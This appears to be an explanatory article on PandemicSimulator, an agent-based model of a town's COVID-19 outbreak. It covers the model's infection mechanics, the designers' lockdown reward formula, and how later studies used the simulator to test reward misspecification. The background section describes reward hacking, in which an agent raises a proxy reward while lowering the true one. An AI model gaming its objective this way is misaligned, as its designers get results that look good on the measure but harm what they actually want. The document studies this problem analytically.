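# PandemicSimulator as a test of proxy rewards in lockdown decisions

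## Background: rewards, proxies and the lockdown decision

PandemicSimulator is an open-source computer model of a small town during a COVID-19 outbreak. In its standard form, the town has 1,000 residents and one hospital with room for ten critically ill patients. Researchers at Sony AI and the University of Texas at Austin built it in 2020 to search for lockdown rules that would keep the hospital from overflowing at the lowest economic cost. They used reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that raise a numerical score. In 2022 a second group used the model to test what happens when that score is incomplete, by training the program on a score that left something out and then evaluating its decisions with a fuller one.

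*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simulator as a proof of concept. No real community had applied its results.

### Lockdown as a sequential decision

A government in an epidemic has to decide repeatedly what to restrict. It closes schools, watches whether hospitals fill or empty, and decides again. Each decision shapes the situation in which it makes the next, mainly because the effects are delayed.

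*Agent-Based Markov Modeling for Improved COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Capobianco, Kompella and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the work, lists the average duration of each stage of infection. A resident who will eventually need a hospital bed carries the virus for just under three days before becoming infectious, goes a little over two more days without symptoms, and reaches the hospital about six days after symptoms start. Today's admissions therefore reflect infections from roughly eleven days ago, and no restriction that begins today can prevent them. Patients who recover occupy their beds for almost eleven days. Meanwhile, the virus spreads. In a run without restrictions, every resident caught it, infections peaked around day 25, and the number of critical cases (simulated people who need a hospital bed) rose well above the hospital's capacity.

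Restrictions cost money immediately, but their benefits come later. A planner who judged each day only by that day's results would never restrict anything, even if the hospital were overflowing, because closing shops loses money that day without freeing any beds. Restrictions look worthwhile only when the planner adds up the results over several weeks.

Kompella and colleagues grant that the ideal response to a new disease would be to stop all non-essential contact until the last infected person has recovered, but a government can do this cheaply only for a very short period. After that, it must decide how strict to be, for how long, and when to reopen. It has to base these decisions on test results and hospital numbers, which in the simulator understate the true spread and lag behind it.

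### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits problems like this. It usually models them as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

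The *agent* is the decision-maker, in this case the town's government. Everything else, from the virus to the residents' daily routines, belongs to the *environment*. Restrictions come in five stages, from 0 (none) to 4 (strictest), and each stage is a bundle of measures. Once a day the agent takes an *action*, which is to raise the stage by one, lower it by one, or keep it. Going from stage 0 to stage 4 therefore takes at least four days.

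Before acting, the agent receives an *observation*, which in the original set-up contains a summary of test results and the current stage. The true number of infected residents is part of the state but not of the observation.

After each day the environment returns a *reward*, a single number for how well that day went. The designers' reward consists of penalties for critical cases beyond the hospital's capacity, for strict stages, and a smaller one for changing the stage, so a perfect day scores zero. An *episode* is one run of the simulated epidemic, after which the town returns to its starting condition. Kompella and colleagues used episodes of 120 days.

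The agent's goal is to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward on day t and γ is the discount factor. Capobianco and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a penalty thirty days away, such as one for an overflowing hospital, still carries about 74 per cent of its full weight in today's choice.

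Training produces a *learned policy*, a function that maps the observation to a change of stage. In PandemicSimulator this function is a neural network called the actor. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the return that will follow from a given situation, and those estimates guide how the actor is adjusted. The designers gave the critic the true infection numbers because it is needed only for training. The actor, which makes the decisions afterwards, never receives them.

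A *rollout* is one simulated run of a learned policy from start to end. Chance affects who meets whom and who falls ill, so a single rollout is weak evidence of how well a policy performs, and Kompella and colleagues compared policies over thirty runs with different random seeds. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return it would earn over infinitely many rollouts.

"Policy" can mean either a trained function or a government measure. Kompella and colleagues used it in both senses, as they explained in a footnote. To avoid confusion, "learned policy" here means the trained function, and "restrictions" means the measures it switches on and off.

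### Simulating residents instead of totals

To learn by trial and error, an agent has to go through many epidemics and will handle most of them badly. Nobody can run such experiments on real people, as Peter Stone, the computer scientist who proposed the project, acknowledged in Sony AI's *The Challenge to Create a Pandemic Simulator* (2021). The agent therefore has to learn in a model, and the kind of model determines which restrictions it can try.

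Epidemiologists have long relied on *compartmental* models. These divide a population into groups such as susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered, treat everyone within a group as identical, and calculate how many people move from one group to the next. In the simplest case, the number of new infections depends on the sizes of the susceptible and infected groups and on one overall contact rate. These models are quick to run and remain useful for forecasting, but they don't represent places such as schools or hairdressers. To study a school closure, a modeller must first assume how much it lowers the contact rate, which is much of what the study is meant to find out.

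An *agent-based* model tracks each person separately. PandemicSimulator gives every resident an age, a home, a daily schedule and a state of health, and simulates who meets whom each hour. When the school closes, pupils stop meeting there but still have contacts at home, and the effect on infections results from these simulated contacts. (The "agents" here are the residents, while the reinforcement learning agent is the government.) Network models fall between the two types because they represent individuals but link them by connections that do not change when people alter their routines.

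Reinforcement learning does not strictly need this detail. Libin and colleagues, whose earlier work Capobianco and colleagues cite, trained a joint policy for eleven British districts on a compartmental model. Capobianco and colleagues argue for the agent-based approach on the grounds that governments were choosing between specific measures at specific places, which a model of group totals cannot distinguish. This approach requires many parameters, and they label some of these, including the testing rates, as their best guesses. That weakness matters less for the later experiments on faulty rewards than it would for public health advice, because those experiments need a plausibly complex environment more than accurate predictions for a particular town.

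### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

Training increases the reward that the designers specified. If that reward leaves out something they care about, the training procedure will not add it.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes the *true reward*, which expresses what people want from the system, from the *proxy reward*, on which the agent trains. Designers use a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise. The paper gives the example of a video site whose engineers would like to improve users' well-being but can only measure clicks and viewing time. In a lockdown, officials can count hospital patients and closed shops. Public anger at restrictions that seem to have no cause is harder to put into a formula, and a proxy reward may omit it.

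*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. It requires no cunning, because ordinary optimisation of an incomplete objective can cause it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues illustrate it with a cleaning robot in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room at 1. Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. A robot that switches from the second plan to the first raises its proxy reward but lowers its true reward.

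If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the problem disappears because the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. Whether leaving something out is harmful therefore depends on how much weight the omitted items carry relative to those that remain.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general condition. A proxy reward P and a true reward T are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

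J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_T(π) > J_T(π′).

They then prove that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Nearly every imperfect proxy is thus hackable in principle. The theorem does not settle whether training will actually reach the harmful policy, which experiments can test. Pan and colleagues tried nine proxy rewards in four environments, and the true reward fell in five cases.

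Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, see two problems with earlier definitions of reward hacking. An agent trained on the exact negative of the true reward will do harm, but it has not hacked a proxy, because the negative was never a reasonable stand-in. An agent with merely mediocre results has not obviously hacked anything either. They therefore introduce a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving that the designers might have had in mind. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations that the base policy encounters, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than following the base policy. This test is stricter than the plain definition and more useful for lockdowns, where the natural question is whether the learned policy does worse than what governments would have done anyway.

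Under any of these definitions, showing that hacking has occurred requires a true reward that someone can calculate. Designers outside the laboratory don't have one, because if they could compute everything they wanted, they would train on it. Experimenters therefore write down a formula, stipulate that it is the true reward, keep it out of training, and use it afterwards to score the learned policy.

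Whether a score is low depends on the baseline, and studies use different ones. Pan and colleagues mostly compare more capable agents with less capable ones trained on the same proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if the best policy for it earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward. An agent can score below the last of these baselines but above the other two.

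Pan and colleagues chose the formula they use to judge a lockdown agent, which also limits what their experiments can establish. When they report that an agent did badly, they mean that it scored badly on this formula, which adds a political penalty for strict measures when few infections are visible. Running more simulations cannot show whether real publics would impose such a penalty.

### From lockdown tool to testbed

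The project began in the spring of 2020, when Stone was attending meetings of the COVID-19 modelling consortium led by the epidemiologist Lauren Meyers at the University of Texas at Austin. He proposed a simulator to his team at Sony AI, and Varun Kompella and Roberto Capobianco led the work, with help from a group at Texas A&M University. The team released a preprint in October 2020 and presented the work at a symposium on AI for social good that November. The journal version, published in August 2021, combined it with a separate study of contact tracing. Throughout, the designers treated their reward as a reasonable statement of the goal, though they said real policymakers should replace its costs with proper estimates.

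In 2022, Pan and colleagues kept the town and its five stages, added the political cost to the true reward, and trained agents on proxies that ignored that cost or gave too little weight to health. Later researchers have mostly used the environment to test remedies for reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised learned policies for reaching situations unlike those a base policy encounters. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill started from the proxy without political cost and corrected it with judgements about which of two rollouts was better. They simulated those judgements from the true reward because collecting enough from experts would have been too expensive. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents to do well under the worst reward function that still correlates with the proxy to a given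 degree.

The most recent of these studies also shows that whether a policy counts as a failure depends on the stipulated reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tried to construct rewards from preferences between imagined outcomes, without running the simulator, and checked the results against two "ground-truth" rewards from Pan and colleagues' work. One balances strictness against infections. The other favours strict, steady restrictions even when infection rates are low, behaviour that the 2025 study had treated as the failure to repair.

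## How the simulated town works

PandemicSimulator runs in one-hour steps. During the day it moves residents between locations and records whom they meet. At night it calculates who has caught the virus, updates the condition of those who already have it, and gives the government the day's test results. Capobianco and colleagues described this cycle most fully in 2021, with several settings that differ from those in the 2020 preprint.

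### One simulated day

The standard town has 300 homes, five offices, a school, a hospital, a cemetery, two restaurants, two bars, four grocery stores, four other shops and four hair salons. Each office has room for 150 workers, and the school has room for 40 staff and 300 pupils. Apart from the hospital's capacity, these numbers are the designers' best guess at a small community. Residents' ages follow the United States distribution, and some residents, chosen at random, are at high risk from the disease. Only retirees live in 15 per cent of the households, and each of the rest includes at least one working adult.

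Minors attend the school for eight hours a day, five days a week, and working adults have a fixed workplace. Adults and retirees go to a grocery store and another shop once a week and to a hair salon once a month. Each household also holds a five-hour party, open to everyone, on a random date each month. These parties represent all other gatherings, including concerts and sports events.

The simulator samples each hour's meetings using three contact rates for each type of location: between workers, between workers and visitors, and between visitors. Each rate is the average share of the people present in a given role whom a person meets in an hour. The rate between office workers is 0.1, so someone in an office with a staff of 150 meets about 15 colleagues an hour. The highest rate is between bar workers (0.7), but the rate between customers in a bar is only 0.1. The designers also set minimum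 numbers of contacts, so teachers and pupils meet even though the rate between them is zero.

Capobianco and colleagues give each resident a 0.99 probability of following the rules in any given hour, however long the restrictions last. Their text defines this parameter as the chance of flouting the rules, but their table labels it as compliance, and the restrictions would achieve almost nothing if residents ignored them 99 per cent of the time. If each hour is independent, a resident has about a 21 per cent chance of breaking a rule at least once in a day. Residents also take no precautions of their own, which matters for any comparison with real lockdowns. Even when ill, they keep to their routine unless the government tells them not to.

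The town is small partly because simulating individuals is slow. A simulated hour takes about 25 milliseconds on a single processor core, so a 120-day epidemic takes a little over a minute. With 10,000 residents, a simulated hour takes half a second and the same epidemic takes 24 minutes. Training an agent on the small town took about ten hours. In informal experiments, Capobianco and colleagues found that larger towns gave generally similar results when they scaled the other settings in proportion. They add that simulating a large population realistically would require a model of how its locations connect, which the simulator lacks.

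### From contact to infection

A susceptible resident's risk depends on how many infectious people they meet and how contagious each of those people is. Every resident k has a personal spread rate, aₖ, which is the probability of passing on the virus in one contact. The simulator draws it from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.0206 and a standard deviation of 0.01, cut off at both ends. The probability that resident i escapes infection during hour t is

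Qᵢ(t) = ∏ (1 − aₖ),

where the product runs over all the infectious people whom i meets in that hour. The probability that i becomes infected at some point in the day is

Pᵢ = 1 − Qᵢ(0) × Qᵢ(1) × … × Qᵢ(23).

If an office worker meets 15 colleagues an hour and a fifth of them are infectious, the worker has three infectious contacts an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour day. At the average spread rate, the chance of avoiding infection from all 24 is 0.9794²⁴, or about 61 per cent, so the chance of infection is about 39 per cent.

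Masks multiply the spread rate by 0.6 and better hygiene multiplies it by 0.8. Together they cut the rate to about 0.0099 and reduce the worker's daily risk to about 21 per cent. If distancing rules also halve the number of contacts, the risk falls to about 11 per cent.

Masks and hygiene cut the risk of each contact by 52 per cent but this worker's risk for the day by only 46 per cent. Without these measures, someone with 24 infectious contacts would often catch the virus from more than one, so blocking one transmission does not always prevent infection. When infectious people are rare, the same measures cut the day's risk by nearly the full 52 per cent.

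A location affects the risk of infection only through the number of contacts there. A contact in a crowded bar is no more dangerous than one in a grocery store, because the equations have no term for ventilation, distance or loud conversation. Residents do vary in how contagious they are. One who is two standard deviations above the mean is about twice as contagious as average, and the designers use this variation to represent super-spreaders.

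### From infection to the hospital

The disease follows a modified SEIR model (susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered). Each epidemic starts with a few randomly chosen residents in the exposed state, meaning they carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on.

PandemicSimulator divides infection into several states. Of the residents who catch the virus, 57 per cent develop symptoms and the rest never do. Both groups are contagious for 2.3 days before the point at which symptoms would appear, and for about four days afterwards if the illness stays mild. Residents without symptoms always recover. Those with symptoms either recover or become critically ill, after which they recover or die. Nobody catches the virus twice, and the simulation includes no vaccine or improvement in treatment.

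Age largely determines who becomes a critical case. Among residents with symptoms, the share who need a hospital bed is below 0.1 per cent for minors, about 5 per cent for ages 18 to 49, 16 per cent for ages 50 to 64, and 26 per cent for ages 65 and over. Within each age group, high-risk residents are ten times as likely to need a bed as low-risk ones.

A critical case goes to the hospital if it has a free bed. Of those admitted, about 3 per cent of the 18-to-49 group and 23 per cent of the oldest group die. Critical cases whom a full hospital cannot take enter a separate state and fare much worse. Their daily recovery rate is 0.0214, while the rate for moving from needing a bed to death is 0.3. If these work as competing rates, weighted by the paper's age-specific death rates, death is the more likely outcome at every age. Hospital overflow therefore directly increases deaths, in addition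 to being penalised in the reward.

Capobianco and colleagues take the capacity of ten from French Red Cross guidance, which recommends 8 to 11 hospital beds per 1,000 people. Elsewhere in their paper they call these intensive-care beds, and Pan and colleagues also label the quantity "ICU usage". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile because a real town has far fewer intensive-care beds than hospital beds, and the Red Cross figure fits ordinary beds better.

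### What the agent observes

Each day the simulator tests 2 per cent of residents without symptoms, 30 per cent of those with symptoms, and every critical case.

These testing rates make the epidemic look smaller than it is. A resident who never develops symptoms is contagious for about six days and has roughly a 12 per cent chance of being tested in that time. For a resident with symptoms, the chance is about 77 per cent. Across both groups, tests find only about half of all infections.

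Test results lag behind infections. The daily chance of being tested rises from 2 to 30 per cent only when symptoms begin, about five days after infection, so a positive result typically arrives a week or so after infection. Hospital numbers are complete, but they lag even further.

Wrong test results add very little to this. The simulator assumes a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a false negative rate of 1 per cent, so about twenty random tests a day would produce roughly one false positive every fifty days across the town. Testing may detect recoveries more slowly, because a resident who has tested positive has only a 3.3 per cent chance of being tested again each day.

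Later users changed some of these conditions. Pan and colleagues varied the random testing rate to give the agent better or worse information. In the version Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, the state is 312 numbers and an episode has 192 steps.

The simulator can also trace contacts through residents' phones, for whatever share of the population takes part. In the designers' tests, randomly testing 2 per cent of residents a day and tracing contacts over five or ten days kept deaths and critical cases about as low as testing 30 per cent a day with a shorter contact history. But none of the five stages includes contact tracing, so the agent cannot switch it on by changing the stage.

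### The five stages

The government may not act until at least five residents are infected. Capobianco and colleagues modelled the stages on those that real cities used.

| Stage | Stay home if sick, better hygiene | Masks | Cut in contact rates | Largest gathering (low risk / high risk) | Closed | Exposure in places still open (stage 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | None | No limit | Nothing | 1.00 |
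| 1 | Yes | No | None | 50 / 25 | Nothing | 0.80 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 30% | 25 / 10 | School, hair salons | 0.34 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 50% | 0 / 0 | School, hair salons, bars, restaurants | 0.24 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 70% | 0 / 0 | School, hair salons, bars, restaurants, offices, retail shops | 0.14 |

The last column multiplies the effects of hygiene, masks and reduced contact. It understates the full effect of each stage because it leaves out closures, limits on gatherings and the isolation of the sick, but it shows that the steps between stages are uneven. The largest change is from stage 1 to stage 2, which more than halves the remaining exposure and also closes the school. In the office example above, the worker's risk falls to 11 per cent only at stage 3, and the office closes at stage 4.

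The rule to stay home if sick, which is in force from stage 1 upwards, applies to people who have tested positive. Extra testing at those stages therefore keeps more contagious people at home as well as giving the agent more information, so an experiment that raises the testing rate also changes the epidemic itself.

Although the simulator represents each school, shop and office separately, the agent can only choose between these bundles of restrictions, so it cannot, for example, reopen the school and leave the hair salons closed. The designers noticed that one learned policy stayed at stage 2 or 3 before reopening the school, but they could not tell whether the school itself was the reason for the delay.

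As a check, Capobianco and colleagues held each stage constant after a short unrestricted period and ran thirty epidemics per stage. Stricter stages lowered the infection peak, the number of critical cases and the number of deaths. For one run per stage, they also mapped each day's contacts and counted the separate groups these formed, since the virus cannot pass between groups that have no contact. The town split into many such groups at stage 4, and on weekends at every stage. On weekdays, the number of groups differed little across stages 0 to 3, probably because offices, which connect many households, stay open until stage 4. The restrictions at stages 2 and 3 mostly make contacts fewer and safer without dividing the town into isolated groups.

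### Calibration and its limits

Calibration means adjusting a model's uncertain settings until its output matches past data. To decide which settings to adjust, the designers first tested how strongly the results depend on spread rates, contact rates and the size of gatherings. Higher spread rates produced earlier and higher peaks and more deaths. Lower contact rates reduced deaths and critical cases, but not in proportion, because almost everyone in such a small town is a contact of some infected person's contact, and the virus can still spread by many routes after a moderate cut. Limits on gatherings had the smallest effect because residents still met elsewhere.

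The designers then fitted the model to Sweden twice, with different results. They chose Sweden, reasoning that it had imposed the fewest restrictions during the first wave and so showed the virus at its most "natural".

For the preprint, Kompella and colleagues adjusted only the average spread rate. They tried values from 0.01 to 0.03 and chose 0.03, which made deaths peak after about 30 days, as in their Swedish data. Since 0.03 was the highest value they tried, a higher one might have fit even better.

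For the journal version, the team used Swedish hospital admissions, which depend less on testing practice than case counts do, and aimed for a peak after about ten weeks. They adjusted the average spread rate and a general cut in contacts together with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try next. This gave a spread rate of 0.02056 and a contact cut of 0.00198, or about 0.2 per cent.

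With the preprint's higher spread rate, the office worker's daily risk would be 52 per cent instead of 39. The change to a lower rate also casts doubt on some of the reported timings. Deaths normally follow admissions, so a peak in deaths at 30 days and a peak in admissions at ten weeks cannot both be counted from the same starting date. The journal version repeats, word for word, the preprint's statement that infections peak around day 25 without restrictions. A virus that spreads more slowly should peak later, so that figure may come from the old settings.

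Other settings had less support from data. Kompella and colleagues describe the contact rates as their best guess in the preprint and as verified through the Swedish calibration in the journal version, yet every rate listed in both versions is identical. The calibration showed that guessed contact rates, combined with a suitable spread rate, can reproduce the timing of one epidemic, but many other combinations might do so as well. The values are only loosely constrained. For example, the team assumed in the preprint that Sweden's own rules cut contacts by 70 per cent, but assumed almost no cut in the journal version.

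Pan and colleagues write that the population attributes and infection dynamics, including the testing and infection rates, are based on data from Austin, Texas. In the journal version, however, the only settings from Austin are how long recovering patients stay in hospital and how long other patients take to die there. The ages are those of the whole United States, the infection rate comes from the Swedish fit, and the testing rates are guesses. Unless Pan and colleagues replaced these settings, their description is true of only a small part of the model.

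The calibration supports the limited claim that a lightly restricted outbreak in the simulator can grow and peak over a realistic number of weeks. Most of the settings for the course of the disease come from published medical studies, so the delays between infection, symptoms and hospital admission are also plausible. An agent trained in this town therefore faces a roughly realistic problem in timing its restrictions.

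The fit to Swedish data does not give comparable support for the size of the outbreak, because Capobianco and colleagues normalised both admissions curves before comparing them. The comparison shows whether simulated and Swedish admissions rise and fall together, but not whether the simulator produces the right number of patients. It also does not test the restrictions, since Sweden restricted little and its data cannot show what stage 3 or stage 4 would do. The simulated effects of those stages depend on assumed cuts in contact, a mask multiplier from a web article and a guessed hygiene multiplier. The fit also covers only the rise to the first peak, while much of the agent's task is to decide when to reopen afterwards.

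Kompella and colleagues acknowledged much of this in their ethics statement. They had calibrated the simulator mainly to show that it could be done, and they wrote that any real use would require historical data from the community concerned and help from local experts.

Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, list the preprint among the many studies that do not check their simulators against the observed course of an epidemic. This criticism is fair if checking means matching the whole curve, since the preprint matched only the time to the peak. Chen and Zilka also tested a different agent-based model, in which people move at random on a grid, and found that the virus ran out of people to infect within days when the simulated population was small. Scaling the results up to a whole country gave case numbers at least hundreds of times too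 high. This result does not apply directly to PandemicSimulator, which has households and daily routines and whose designers never claimed that it represents a country. But without restrictions, its epidemic also infects every resident, and Capobianco and colleagues name the small population as one reason why the simulator does not follow the Swedish data beyond the peak.

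## The designers' reward and the lockdown policies it produced

Kompella and colleagues expressed their aim of avoiding hospital overflow at the lowest economic cost in a formula that scores each simulated day. The team kept the formula and its weights in the journal version:

r = −0.4 × max((n − C) / C, 0) − 0.1 × s^1.5 / 4^1.5 − 0.02 × |s − s′|

Here n is the number of critical cases, C is the hospital's capacity, s is today's stage and s′ is yesterday's. The terms are, in order, the penalty for hospital overflow, the stage cost and the stability penalty.

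### What each day costs

The overflow penalty is zero until critical cases exceed the hospital's capacity of ten. Each patient above that lowers the day's reward by 0.04, so twenty critical cases lower it by 0.4.

The stage penalty rises from 0 at stage 0 to 0.1 at stage 4. The table shows the equivalent number of patients over capacity, and the undiscounted total penalty for staying at one stage throughout a 120-day episode.

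| Stage | Daily cost | Increase over the stage below | Patients over capacity with the same daily cost | Cost of 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 2.5 | 12.0 |

A day at stage 4 therefore carries the same penalty as having 2.5 patients over hospital capacity for a day. The agent can exceed capacity, but it incurs a penalty for each patient over the limit. If it could only choose between staying at stage 4 and running two patients over capacity indefinitely, the overflow would score better, with a daily penalty of 0.08 instead of 0.1. The agent rarely faces such a static choice because infections multiply when restrictions are loose. Thirty days at stage 4 carry a penalty of 3.0, so a month of full lockdown is worthwhile under this formula only if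 it prevents more than 75 patient-days of overflow.

The exponent of 1.5 reduces the stage penalty for the middle stages. If the penalty rose linearly, it would be 0.025 a day at stage 1 and 0.05 at stage 2. The exponent halves the first figure and cuts the second by almost 30 per cent. It also favours steady, moderate restrictions over short, severe ones. Two days at stage 2 incur a total penalty of 0.07, while one day at stage 4 and one at stage 0 incur 0.1, even before the stability penalty is added.

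Capobianco and colleagues call this mapping from stages to costs "arbitrary". (They also call it linear, which it would be only with an exponent of 1.) The numbers are not based on economic data, so the agent cannot discover whether a month of closed offices is worth a given number of hospital patients, which the designers decided when they chose the weights.

The stability penalty is a *shaping* term, which designers add to steer learning rather than to express a separate goal. Each change of one stage lowers the reward by 0.02, as much as half a patient-day of overflow. Dropping from stage 4 to stage 3 for one day reduces the stage penalty by 0.035 but adds 0.04 for the two changes, a net loss. A two-day drop reduces the stage penalty by 0.07, which outweighs the 0.04. The stability penalty is therefore just large enough to discourage switching back and forth every day.

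### Infections and deaths

The formula has no term for infections or deaths. As long as there are enough hospital beds, a town with hundreds of sick people scores the same as a healthy town at the same lockdown stage.

If cases arrived at an even pace, all 1,000 simulated residents could catch the virus and about eight could die without any health penalty. With the simulator's age-specific hospital rates and the age structure of the United States, such an epidemic produces roughly fifty critical cases. At about eleven days each, they need some 550 bed-days, and the ten hospital beds provide 1,200 in an episode.

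The overflow term counts people in critical condition, so a patient who dies stops adding to the penalty. In the simulator, people who need a bed and cannot get one die at a rate of 0.3 a day, or after a little over three days on average. Such a patient would add about 0.13 to the penalty before dying, roughly as much as 32 hours at stage 4. A patient who stayed critically ill for ten days in the same overflow and then recovered would add three times as much.

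Other researchers have included deaths directly in the reward. Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020), in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, treat a week of lockdown in an average district as being as bad as 0.2 infections or 0.1 deaths per million people. Readers can therefore see, and dispute, that the reward counts one death as equivalent to two infections. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for infectious disease control, describes another reward that adds up the economic benefits from available individuals and subtracts a penalty based on the number of deaths. The survey's examples rest on different assumptions about how restrictions affect an economy, so there was no standard reward for the designers to depart from.

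The focus on hospitals is not unusual either. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) also weighs intensive-care occupancy against the burden of restrictions, using a formula based on simulations and discussions with experts. In that formula, the burden depends on how long the current measure has lasted, so it can grow over time. The PandemicSimulator formula applies the same penalty to the sixtieth consecutive day at stage 4 as to the first.

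Chen and Zilka keep health and economic outcomes as separate entries in a reward vector, rather than fixing one exchange rate between them, and look for policies that suit different priorities. Whoever uses the results then decides how to weigh lives against livelihoods. However, Chen and Zilka's economic cost is not calibrated to real costs either.

Leaving deaths out of the reward may do less harm in PandemicSimulator than it would elsewhere. Patients without a hospital bed are much more likely to die, so an agent that prevents overflow also prevents many deaths, though the formula does not reward it for preventing the rest.

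### Training the agent

The designers trained the agent with *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. It is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from stored records of earlier days, even if the actor would now behave differently.

The designers chose this algorithm partly because it uses one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to evaluate them. This let them give the true infection numbers to the critic alone. In deep Q-learning, a common alternative, a single network estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so any input the network uses in training must also be available when the agent is in use.

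In the designers' plots, the summary of test results divides residents into five groups: no known infection, infected, critical, recovered and dead. The number of recovered residents helps the actor tell an early outbreak from a late one, even when both have the same number of current infections. Because the summary also counts deaths, the actor can respond to them, although its reward doesn't include them.

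"Soft" refers to a small bonus for unpredictable choices, which keeps the agent trying alternatives during training. The designers gave this bonus a weight of 0.01. With three possible actions, choosing completely at random adds about 0.011 a day to the reward, nearly as much as a day at stage 1 subtracts. A change of stage subtracts 0.02, so the bonus is not negligible, and it may have left the agent indecisive when two actions had almost equal value.

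In the journal version, both networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and training took about two million steps. A step is more plausibly one simulated hour than one day, which would mean the agent experienced around 700 epidemics rather than nearly 17,000. At the simulator's reported speed, 17,000 epidemics would have taken about two weeks on one processor core, but Capobianco and colleagues report about ten hours. For the preprint, the team used 128 units per layer and about one million steps.

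### The hand-made schedules

For comparison, the designers wrote three simple schedules. Each stays at stage 0 until ten people are infected, moves to stage 4 for 30 days, and then reopens at a different speed. The last column below shows the result of applying the designers' formula to each schedule's restrictions and changes of stage, leaving out any overflow.

| Schedule | Reopening after 30 days at stage 4 | Cost of restrictions and changes |
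|---|---|---|
| S0-4-0 | Straight to stage 0 | 3.2 |
| S0-4-0-FI ("fast, incremental") | Five days each at stages 3, 2 and 1 | 3.7 |
| S0-4-0-GI ("gradual incremental") | Ten days each at stages 3, 2 and 1 | 4.3 |

The gradual schedule led to the fewest deaths. Slower reopening made the peaks longer but smaller, and a second wave followed as soon as the town returned to stage 0. Compared with immediate reopening, the gradual schedule receives an extra penalty of 1.1, so it scores better only if it avoids at least 28 patient-days of overflow.

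All three schedules can jump from stage 0 to stage 4 in a single day, an advantage over the agent, which needs four. But once the lockdown has begun, they follow the calendar regardless of what happens in the hospital.

The designers also simulated approximations of what Sweden and Italy did early in the pandemic. The Swedish schedule has only two stages, starting with no restrictions and moving to a mild stage in which sick residents stay home, everyone practises better hygiene and gatherings are limited to 50 people. Nothing closes and nobody has to wear a mask. Sweden actually recommended but did not require remote work, and treated school pupils differently by age, which the designers simplified to "roughly stage 1".

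The Italian schedule rises through all five stages and later eases to stage 3 and then stage 2. Its stages differ from the agent's. Italian stage 2 closes the school and cuts contact rates by 20 per cent, without masks, while the agent's stage 2 adds masks, closes hair salons and cuts contact rates by 30 per cent. At stages 3 and 4, the Italian rules for masks, gatherings and contact rates match the agent's, but the Italian schedule closes shops earlier, at stage 3.

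In the simulation, the Italian schedule led to fewer deaths than the Swedish one and made the epidemic only slightly longer. This ranking was the same in both versions of the study, even though the cut in contacts assumed in the preprint was larger for Sweden's mild stage than for Italy's stage 3.

We can't learn much about the two countries from either version of the comparison. The designers date both schedules "through February 2020", but Italy did not impose its national lockdown until March. They also acknowledge that the comparison ignores economic cost, and including it under their own formula could reverse the ranking. Under the agent's reward, 120 days of Sweden's mild stage would incur a total penalty of about 1.5, while one month of Italy's strictest stage would incur 3.0. The Italian schedule would score higher only if it prevented enough overflow to make up the difference.

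### How the learned policy compared

Capobianco and colleagues ran the learned policy and the gradual schedule in thirty epidemics with different random seeds. The learned policy did better on all four measures: peak infections, hospital overflow, deaths and total reward. The overflow result implies that the gradual schedule exceeded hospital capacity in at least some runs, although the designers write elsewhere that the schedule prevents overflow.

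The stages the learned policy chose varied between epidemics because it reacted to test results and hospital numbers. Some details differ between the two versions of the study.

| | 2020 preprint | 2021 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread rate | 0.03 | 0.0206 |
| Brief oscillation around day 40 | Between stages 3 and 4 | Between stages 2 and 3 |
| A decision every three days | Performs well | As good as daily decisions |
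| A decision every seven days | Slightly lower reward | As good as daily decisions |
| Pause before reopening the school | At stage 2 | At stage 2 or 3 |

A virus that spreads more slowly needs less strict measures and leaves more time to react, which could explain most of these differences. The preprint's town was also different, with larger offices and no bars or restaurants.

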